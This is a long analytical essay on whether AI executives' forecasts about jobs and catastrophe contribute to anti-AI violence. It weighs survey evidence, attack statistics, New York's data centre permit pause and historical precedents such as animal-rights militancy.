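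Surveys had put support for political violence in the United States at anywhere from 8 to 40 per cent, while actual political violence amounted to little more than 1 per cent of violent hate crimes. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) investigated this discrepancy and concluded that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated the estimates. When they corrected for both, their median estimate was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier work. They also found that inattention had made the relationships between support for violence and its supposed causes look about four times as strong as they were. The 2026 study may have included checks to catch careless respondents, so these findings don't refute it, but they are a reason to find out how its researchers dealt with such respondents.

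Even attentive respondents may understand a question differently from the researcher. When an automated interviewer at Ohio State University asked people to explain their answers, many turned out to have understood "use of force" as legal action, removing a president from office or non-violent use of the military. Support also depends on the act, as Zeitzoff and Gold found in *Cyber and contentious politics* when they asked a diverse sample of Americans about the tactics of radical environmentalists. A respondent who says that force against a data centre is sometimes justified might be thinking of a blockade, an injunction or a bomb.

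Following the same people over time would help with some of these problems. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2025) did this for 18 life events in *Life events and change in support for political violence*, comparing people's answers on 35 measures of political violence in 2022 and 2023. A similar study of fear of technology could show whether people became more likely to approve of violence after becoming more afraid. Lifelong suspicion of authority couldn't easily explain such a change, although a new source of distrust still might.

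### Does promotion create the fear?

Even if fear of technology led people to approve of violence, executives would be to blame only if their talk had caused the fear, and there is little research on whether it does. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults about the 2024 presidential election. Four out of five worried about AI's role in spreading false information. People who had used tools like ChatGPT were about as worried as others, but those who followed the news, especially on television, tended to worry more.

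This suggests that people get at least some of their fear of AI from what they hear about it. But people who are already worried may watch more news. The news about AI also includes critics, crimes and fake videos as well as chief executives. Personal experience may matter more for other fears, since Palm and colleagues did find that using a chatbot was related to how concerned people were about AI's possible effects.

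More Americans are concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and government surveillance than about its effect on jobs, which is the fear that evangelism would be most likely to produce. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 American adults in February and early March. About 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation, 76 per cent about government surveillance and 62 per cent about the job market. Chief executives do not promise more misinformation, but their forecasts may have helped to make a majority of adults concerned about jobs.

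Americans don't seem to fear technology in general. YouGov found that 72 per cent thought computers had a positive effect on their own lives and 66 per cent thought the same of smartphones, compared with 30 per cent for AI. Someone trying to win people who dislike AI over to Kaczynski's doctrine would therefore have to persuade most of them to give up technology they like, a difficulty that someone who only wants to attack AI companies would not face.

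### What experiments have tested

An experiment can test whether a message causes support for violence, because the researcher randomly assigns who hears it. There appears to be no published experiment that shows people promotion of AI, claims that AI is inevitable, or apocalyptic warnings about AI, and then measures their support for violence.

In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was already affecting jobs and what it might do later. She measured their policy preferences, not their support for violence. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This is weak evidence against the view that AI evangelism contributes to extremism, because a forecast of unemployment that doesn't change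 people's opinions on trade policy probably won't lead many of them to approve of violence. However, Zhang's messages predated ChatGPT and didn't come from a billionaire selling the technology, and a message with no effect on the average worker could still affect a few.

Experiments that measure approval of violence have mostly concerned party politics. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization (2026)* tested how people respond to disagreement from their own party or agreement from the other one. Support for violence, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, did not change meaningfully in either case. Most participants already rejected violence, so support could hardly have fallen much. It had plenty of room to rise, but the treatments were meant to calm people, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of a message that might inflame them.

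Other experiments suggest that messages can sometimes change support for violence. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalysed studies from 1995 to 2025, includes an American experiment that aimed to reduce support and an Indian one that aimed to increase it. Young people were by far the most affected in both. This adds to the concern that executives' forecasts are harmful, because young people are also the ones who hear that AI will take entry-level jobs.

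Giving people a particular person to hate may also increase support for violence. *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (Good Authority, 2026) describes a survey that asked Americans which one person was doing the most harm to the country. Many were willing to support aggression or even violence against that person. This fits Veilleux-Lepage's emphasis on named targets, though the people who chose a politician may have had no strong feelings about Altman or Amodei.

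Researchers could directly test whether messages about AI increase approval of violence by showing one group a cheerful promise about AI, a second a forecast of job losses, a third the same forecast with a claim that nobody can stop it, and a fourth something unrelated. But if 3 per cent of people normally approve of violence and a message raises this to 4 per cent, the experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A smaller experiment would be more likely to miss the change, so finding no effect would not rule one out.

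### Anger at being ignored

Several surveys are more consistent with the view that violence comes from harms for which no one is held accountable than with either view about rhetoric. In June 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost described a study that asked people how angry they were and whether they believed public officials cared about their opinions. Among those who felt ignored, angrier people were more supportive of political violence and of threatening messages to party leaders. Anger made much less difference among people who thought officials listened.

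*Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) reports similar results from four European countries. People who felt that society shut out their group were more likely to support political violence, although how they felt about politics could strengthen or weaken the link. These are only associations, and neither study was about AI. But if they carry over, a forecast of job losses could do little to raise support for violence among people who trust their government to help, and more among people who don't. Few Americans trust their government to regulate AI, so many of the people who hear these forecasts may lack that trust.

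Fear of technology may also reflect a loss that has little to do with money. *People who think the world lacks meaning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who see the world as meaningless are more likely to support political violence. That sense of meaninglessness resembles what Lubrano calls a threat to ontological security, the worry that machines will take away people's sense of what they are. Altman's remark about a future in which people invent jobs to play "a silly status game" could conceivably feed that worry even in someone who expects to be rich.

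The 2026 association concerns fear, but anger may be more important. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, argues that people in countries where terrorism is rare may respond to it with more anger than terror, and that the two emotions lead them to want different things done. The same could be true of AI. Anger makes people want someone punished, whereas fear may only lead them to avoid what frightens them.

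### Young people and a falling trend

Anger about AI has grown quickly among the young. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup survey, released in March 2026, in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 per cent, while the share who felt excited had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* reports that young adults are also the most likely to support political violence in many recent surveys. But young adults were more supportive of violence in surveys from before ChatGPT as well, so these findings don't show that anger about AI is making them violent.

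The evidence on sex is less consistent. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, who have surveyed Americans every year since 2022, found more support for violence among men. The reanalysis of earlier studies found little evidence that gender was related to support, although research on who commits violence does find a link. If that is right, a poll showing that women dislike AI as much as men do would be a poor guide to who might attack an AI company, because many of the people who share that opinion belong to groups that rarely act on it.

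Support for political violence has not risen along with anger about AI. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reports that both support for political violence and willingness to hurt people fell on the left and the right in the United States before the November midterms. Garen Wintemute, who directs the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, concluded that a spiral of escalating political violence "is not inevitable". The decline counts against the idea that talk about AI is pushing large numbers of Americans towards violence, since it came in a year when executives were still forecasting mass automation and several were warning of catastrophe.

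The overall fall in support for political violence doesn't settle whether AI evangelism contributes to extremism, because support might have fallen even further without it. The surveys also cover political violence in general, so approval of attacks on AI companies could have risen while overall support fell. Researchers could find out at fairly low cost by asking about those attacks every year.

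Most angry people express their anger without violence. PsyPost describes a survey of about 6,000 American adults that asked whom they expect AI to harm. The researchers predicted that political movements would form around these beliefs, because people who think a group is suffering unfairly tend to support politicians who promise to stop it.

### Believing that the end is near

Abrams notes that nearly 40 per cent of Americans in a 2022 poll said that "we are living in the end times". But she names no study showing that this belief makes people more willing to support or commit extreme acts.

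The figure may count against her. Forty per cent of American adults is more than 100 million people, and almost none of them are violent. Many hold the belief for religious reasons and expect God to decide how the world ends, so they have no reason to attack anyone to prevent it. The Pew Research Center, which conducted the poll, also found that people who believed they were living in the end times were less likely than others to consider climate change a very serious problem. Belief in an approaching end can evidently make people calmer about a particular danger.

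Fear of extinction by AI differs from belief in the end times because people would cause the disaster and could stop it. The end-times poll doesn't measure that fear, and the suspect in the Altman case seems to have drawn his from arguments about computers rather than scripture. To test Abrams's claim, researchers would have to ask people whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe, whether they think anyone can prevent it, and what they would support doing about it.

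The UC Davis surveys come closer to measuring the accelerationist version of apocalyptic belief, in which people want the collapse. In 2024, 6.5 per cent of respondents strongly or very strongly agreed that the United States would have a civil war within a few years, but only 3.6 per cent, equivalent to over nine million adults, agreed as strongly that the country needed one "to set things right".

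### Five attackers among 260 million adults

Far more people say in surveys that they approve of political violence than are known to commit it. In the 2024 UC Davis survey, 26.2 per cent of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. This is a broad measure, since approving of violence for any one aim was enough to be counted. Far fewer people say they would take part. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in data from 2022 that under 3 per cent were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political ends. In another survey reported by PsyPost, 2.7 per cent said they were very or completely willing to use violence against the government. That corresponds to about 7.1 million adults, nearly all of whom will not do so.

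A hypothetical example shows why this makes the effect of rhetoric hard to detect. Suppose that 1 per cent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, or 2.6 million people, approve of violence against AI companies, and that five of them carry out an attack in a year. That is one attacker for every 520,000 people who approve, so police who treated approval as a warning sign would be wrong about almost all of their suspects.

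The number of attacks would also vary from year to year by chance. If attacks happen independently and average five a year, chance alone will produce six or more in about 38 per cent of years and ten or more in about 3 per cent. In one of those rare years with ten or more, commentators looking for a reason why attacks had doubled would find a recent alarming statement by a chief executive.

If rhetoric raised the average from five attacks a year to six, that 20 per cent increase would be well worth preventing. But nobody could notice it by watching the news, since the share of years with six or more attacks would rise from about 38 per cent to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to count attacks for roughly 85 years before the rhetoric began and 85 years after.

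A large effect would be easier to see. If rhetoric doubled the average to ten attacks a year, about five years of counts before the rhetoric began and five years after would be enough to detect the change. But executives have been forecasting that AI will take people's jobs for only about four years, and nobody has kept a consistent count of attacks. Attacks also tend to cluster because one attacker may inspire another, as Moreno-Gama allegedly hoped to do, so a bad year is even weaker evidence of a lasting change.

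Veilleux-Lepage's point that grievance is necessary but not sufficient for violence can explain why millions of people approve of violence but don't commit it. It doesn't establish how much difference more grievance would make.

In the example, the number of attacks depends on how many people approve and on the chance that any one of them will act. If rhetoric doubled the number who approve to 5.2 million, attacks would double to ten a year, provided the new supporters were as likely to act as the old ones. They would probably be less committed, so the increase would be smaller. Rhetoric might also persuade nobody new but double the chance that an existing supporter acts. Attacks would again rise to ten a year, but a survey of approval would not detect the change.

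## Whether changing the message would reduce the risk

Each explanation for the violence suggests a remedy. If talk of an unstoppable AI is to blame, executives should talk about AI differently, and Abrams also wants them to tone down their warnings of catastrophe. If unaddressed harms are to blame, governments and companies should address them. If the threat label does damage, officials should use it less. Changing the message looks like the easiest remedy, and executives have already partly tried it.

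### What executives changed

On 26 May 2026, about six weeks after the attack on his home, Altman told a bank's conference in Sydney that AI would not bring a "jobs apocalypse". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this".

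Other leaders also softened. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that by June Suleyman had walked back his comments about automating office work. Amodei wrote that month that he had warned about jobs to give policymakers and businesses a better chance to adapt, not to be a prophet of doom. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that he still thought lasting job losses were possible. Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah hardly softened. In the week of Altman's speech, Olah told a Vatican conference there was a "real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

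Executives had begun speaking more carefully before the firebomb, so it did not start the change. In February, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was already talking about the jobs AI could create, a year after saying it would shrink his workforce. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, attributes the new tone to planned share sales, public anger, and employment figures that showed no mass job losses. *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026), from the Italian newspaper Il Post, similarly says that executives realised apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business. If their reasons were commercial, they may return to the old message when investors want to hear about disruption again.

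They also changed only part of the message. Altman withdrew his forecast about jobs but stood by his forecast about the technology, and he did not say that the public could stop or redirect AI. Veilleux-Lepage's argument depends on people both expecting a loss and feeling helpless. Someone who followed the industry through 2026 would have heard in May that their job was safer than they had thought, and in September that AI was dangerous enough to slow down.

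### Softer words during layoffs

Meta began cutting 8,000 jobs in May. Zuckerberg later told an interviewer that there should in theory be more jobs in future, provided companies make people more productive faster than they automate their work. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs and said the cuts had nothing to do with AI. That may be true, but an employee who heard Jassy's earlier forecast has some reason to doubt it. The new explanation, that Amazon wanted fewer layers of management and a revived culture, leaves out who chose to dismiss her, just as "AI is reshaping every industry" did.

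There is little sign so far that the new tone has won people over. In July, Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium* (2026) cited a Gallup poll that put Americans' confidence in Big Tech at a new low. The poll suggests that softer words don't work quickly, but it can't show that they don't work at all, because the question covers much more than jobs and trust may take years to recover.

Whether the softer words hide a real risk depends on the workers in question. A study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs found that employment at the firms spending most on AI grew about 10 per cent faster than at similar firms that hadn't adopted it. Firms that are doing well can afford both software and staff, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, with the losses falling mainly on Generation Z and entry-level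 workers. A young graduate could reasonably feel that Altman's delight was premature, even though losses on this scale are not an apocalypse.

Reassurance also carries a risk that alarm doesn't. If heavy job losses come in 2028, some people will conclude that the companies lied until the share sales were over. Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026), the host's account of the same event, reports better advice from Altman, which was that leaders should be transparent about uncertainty. An executive who followed it would say that he doesn't know how many jobs will go and that much depends on what governments and employers decide. This is probably true, and it points listeners to decisions they can try to influence.

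The OpenAI non-profit's $250 million for workers is more than a change of message, because it costs money. But at Goldman's rate of loss, AI eliminates about 192,000 jobs a year, and $250 million split among that many people is roughly $1,300 each. That might pay for a short course, but it would not replace a salary for long. How people feel about the money will depend on whether someone who has lost a job can get any of it.

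### What New York paused

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that made New York the first state to pause large data centres. The order is narrower than the statewide moratorium many headlines described, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) explains. It requires the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. It exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and does not affect local government permits. Applications that the department had already judged complete can also proceed, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

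Hochul described a pause of up to a year, but the order lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of how data centres affect energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities, and it sets no deadline for that study. By the end of December 2026, the department must also hold a technical conference on connecting data centres to the grid, and it must publish proposals by 12 February 2027.

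At the beginning of December the pause was still in force, and a stricter bill that the legislature had passed in June was on its way to Hochul. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many residents and environmental campaigners wanted her to sign it. According to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026), the bill would impose a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, and she has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for amendments. It would also require hearings at which residents learn how much water and electricity a project is expected to use.

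No other state has gone as far as New York. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (Associated Press, via ABC11, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that most restrictions are still local. Denmark has paused new grid connections.

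### Can regulation keep a grievance inside institutions?

At the July webinar, Veilleux-Lepage welcomed the New York order. "Regulation isn't necessarily like concession to grievance," he said. He argued that pausing construction while the state studies and publishes the effects on water and the environment "helps to narrow the accountability gap." According to the Program on Extremism's summary, he argued that regulation keeps grievances inside institutions.

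Suppose a farmer lives near the proposed 500-megawatt data centre in Genesee County and worries about her well. Before the order, she could have asked the developer, the county or the state, and each might have sent her to another. The order now requires one department to hold a public hearing, take her comments and publish what it finds about water. She may still lose, but unlike the man who was refused disability payments, she will know who made the finding and have something specific to dispute.

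This works only for the harms that the study covers, which will not include lost jobs, surveillance or extinction. In January Moreno-Gama told Mills he wanted a moratorium on data centres, but his aim was to prevent superintelligence. One state pausing permits because of its electricity grid, while developers build in Texas, would not have reassured him much.

The order also doesn't touch zoning or building permits, so town councillors still cast the votes that their neighbours see. Ron Gibson would have been just as exposed under a rule like New York's. A state could move the most bitterly contested decisions from part-time councillors to a body with better security, but residents would then have less influence over the result, which might create the grievance that Veilleux-Lepage wants to avoid.

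Nobody has yet shown that the pause has reduced threats or violence. Researchers could compare threats against officials in New York and neighbouring states before and after July, though officials there had little experience of the largest data centres before then.

### The industry's objection

Veilleux-Lepage complained that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. In public, the industry's objections to the New York order were mostly about money. "Twelve months is far too long," said Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Meta and Google. She said it would encourage companies to invest elsewhere "instead of working with communities and state agencies". NetChoice, another trade group, called the order "a self-inflicted wound" and "effectively indefinite" in *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy*. A plumbers'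 and pipefitters' union said the order "kills good-paying union jobs".

The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* adds that the state may lose life-saving innovations. That is hard to assess, since a data centre refused in New York will often open somewhere else. The loss of building work is easier to believe, and people who lose it have their own grievance, as the Maine town would have had if Mills had signed.

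City Journal's commentary *New York's Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake* comes closest to arguing that the pause rewards pressure. It predicts that the pause will leave "a radical faction more in control". But the faction it means includes Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator who sponsored the stricter bill. She won an election and persuaded a majority of legislators, and a democracy is supposed to reward such pressure. The objection would be serious if officials had acted because someone fired a gun or threw a firebomb, but nothing suggests that Hochul did. She cited electricity bills, water and noise, and she had an election coming. An attacker might still believe that violence had helped, and officials can make that less plausible by explaining which hearings and complaints persuaded them.

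NetChoice prefers a pledge under which developers pay the full cost of the energy, water and infrastructure they need. If developers kept the pledge, it would address the complaint about electricity bills without stopping construction. But residents would have to take the word of companies that many of them already distrust, and the pledge wouldn't help people who object to the noise or don't want the building there at all.

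Other opponents appealed to the race with China. The Next Web's *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026) quotes the investor Bill Ackman as writing, "China is not putting moratoriums on data centers." If the evangelism view is right, this is an unwise reply to people who have just won something by lawful means, because it implies that the country can't risk letting them win.

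### Building with the neighbours

Lubrano advised companies to "build with, not next to" the communities around them by giving those communities a meaningful part in planning. Both panellists thought it imperative to communicate more with people whose industries AI threatens.

New York's order is meant to help with the first of these. It gave the state's development agency 60 days to produce a framework that towns could use when bargaining with developers. A town might ask for a community fund, new infrastructure, local hiring, apprenticeships or regular public reports. Towns don't have to use the framework and developers don't have to agree to anything, whereas the stricter bill would require large data centres to pay for programmes in their host communities.

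Louisiana gives some idea of what companies deliver without negotiating such an agreement. According to NetChoice, local businesses there have won contracts worth more than $1.6 billion from data centre projects, and developers have promised over $1 billion for roads and water systems. Both figures come from the industry, and some of the promised work may not be done yet. NetChoice doesn't say whether residents helped decide how the money would be used. In Lubrano's terms, this might still be building next to people, though more generously.

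It also matters who receives the money. The Next Web cites a Georgia Tech study which found that metropolitan counties capture most of the gains from data centres, while rural communities host the buildings and pay more for electricity. So a county-wide total that impresses a developer can mean little to the people who live near the data centre.

"Build with" also implies that the company will build. In November, voters favoured limits in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres, and some of them wanted no data centre on any terms. Those people may become angrier if a consultation can change details such as the colour of the fence but can't stop the project. Companies that want the benefits of consultation probably have to accept that it will sometimes stop a project.

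### Protecting people, and who is left exposed

More security for chief executives makes sense whatever motivates the attackers, because it stops some attacks and gives police more time to stop others. But Veilleux-Lepage warned of a substitution effect, in which attacks become more likely to fall on AI researchers, conferences and local officials as companies better protect their leaders and data centres.

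Economists have found the same effect in other kinds of terrorism. In a 1993 study of international attacks over two decades, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations of people outside them rose.

Better security for executives is unlikely to send every attacker to another target. Someone fixated on one executive may not want another target, and someone acting in a crisis may give up or get caught while looking for one. Suppose better security prevents ten attacks on executives, but four of the would-be attackers attack local officials instead. There are six fewer attacks in total, but the officials are worse off and had no say in the companies' spending. That is a reason for somebody to pay for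 local officials' security too, since few towns can match what an AI company spends on protecting its chief executive.

Lubrano also recommends making infrastructure more resilient, so that it recovers quickly, and adding redundancy, so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest. These measures have an advantage over guards and fences because accelerationists attack power supplies in the hope of causing a collapse, and the attack fails if the power stays on. They also protect against storms and hostile states, so the money isn't wasted if anti-tech extremism fades. They do much less to stop an attacker who is targeting a particular person.

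Guards and spare cables offer little protection against an employee who turns against the company. Veilleux-Lepage called such insiders a largely unexamined risk and potentially the most catastrophic one. What executives say inside the company may matter more to these employees than anything they tell the public.

### How earlier campaigns declined

The closest American precedent is the sabotage by the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, which attacked property in the name of animals and the environment. According to HSToday, they carried out more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson over three decades without killing anyone. HSToday attributes the decline in attacks to the crackdown on domestic terrorism after September 2001, especially Operation Backfire, an FBI investigation that ran from 2004 to 2008.

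The dates make this less certain. According to the same account, the campaign peaked in the 1990s, so it may have been weakening before the crackdown. The main Operation Backfire indictment, in January 2006, concerned attacks between 1996 and 2001, so the people charged had apparently stopped several years before their arrest. The arrests may well have deterred others, but the lull didn't last. A new generation has been emerging since the early 2010s, and some groups are more willing than their predecessors to endorse killing. Policing may have reduced the violence for a while without removing the reasons for it.

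Britain's animal rights militancy is a better case for comparing the remedies, because companies, the government and the police responded to it at different times. Companies under attack sometimes gave in. In 2005 a family in Staffordshire announced that it would stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories, after a campaign of intimidation in which activists stole a relative's remains from her grave. Earlier closures of breeding farms hadn't satisfied the most committed campaigners, and several of them went on to lead a larger campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company. This is the strongest evidence for the industry's fear that concessions invite more pressure.

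The government also made concessions, ending cosmetics testing on animals in 1998, but the campaign against Huntingdon began the following year. The campaign weakened after Parliament created new offences in 2005 and police arrested its leaders in 2007, and it closed in 2014. That year, British research organisations launched a formal agreement to speak more openly about their work on animals. Some scientists had begun speaking openly in public by 2006, but most of the change in how institutions talked came after the worst violence, so it can't have caused the decline.

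In both histories, policing seems to explain the decline in violence better than changed rhetoric does. That doesn't justify watching everyone, since the British arrests were for blackmail and intimidation, not opposition to animal testing. The Huntingdon militants objected to animal experiments on principle, as Kaczynski's followers object to technology, so partial reform was never likely to satisfy them. People who want compensation or quieter data centre cooling are easier to satisfy, so concessions may work better on many of AI's opponents than they did on animal rights militants.

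### Which remedies depend on the evangelism claim?

One way to choose among the remedies is to compare how much good each would do if the theory behind it were wrong. Even if unanswered harms have nothing to do with violence, a benefits agency would treat people better by naming an official who can overturn a computer's decision, and residents would still learn about their water from the New York study. Whichever theory is correct, it is right to record attacks consistently, and for police to investigate death threats against councillors while leaving alone people who complain about their electricity bills.

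Some changes to the message would be easier to make than others. Executives would lose little if they stopped saying that nobody can prevent AI from transforming everything, because the claim gives listeners no information they could use. They could also admit how uncertain they are about AI's effect on jobs. Both changes would make their statements more accurate, which is reason enough to ask for them without proof that evangelism contributes to violence.

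Keeping quiet about job losses that Amodei really expects would deprive workers and legislators of a warning he thinks companies owe them. The only benefit would be any violence the silence prevented, so the trade-off makes sense only if the evangelism claim is true and the effect is fairly large. The case for suppressing warnings of extinction likewise depends on Abrams's view. Her view has better support than the evangelism claim because of the Altman case, but silence would also do far more harm if the warnings were correct.
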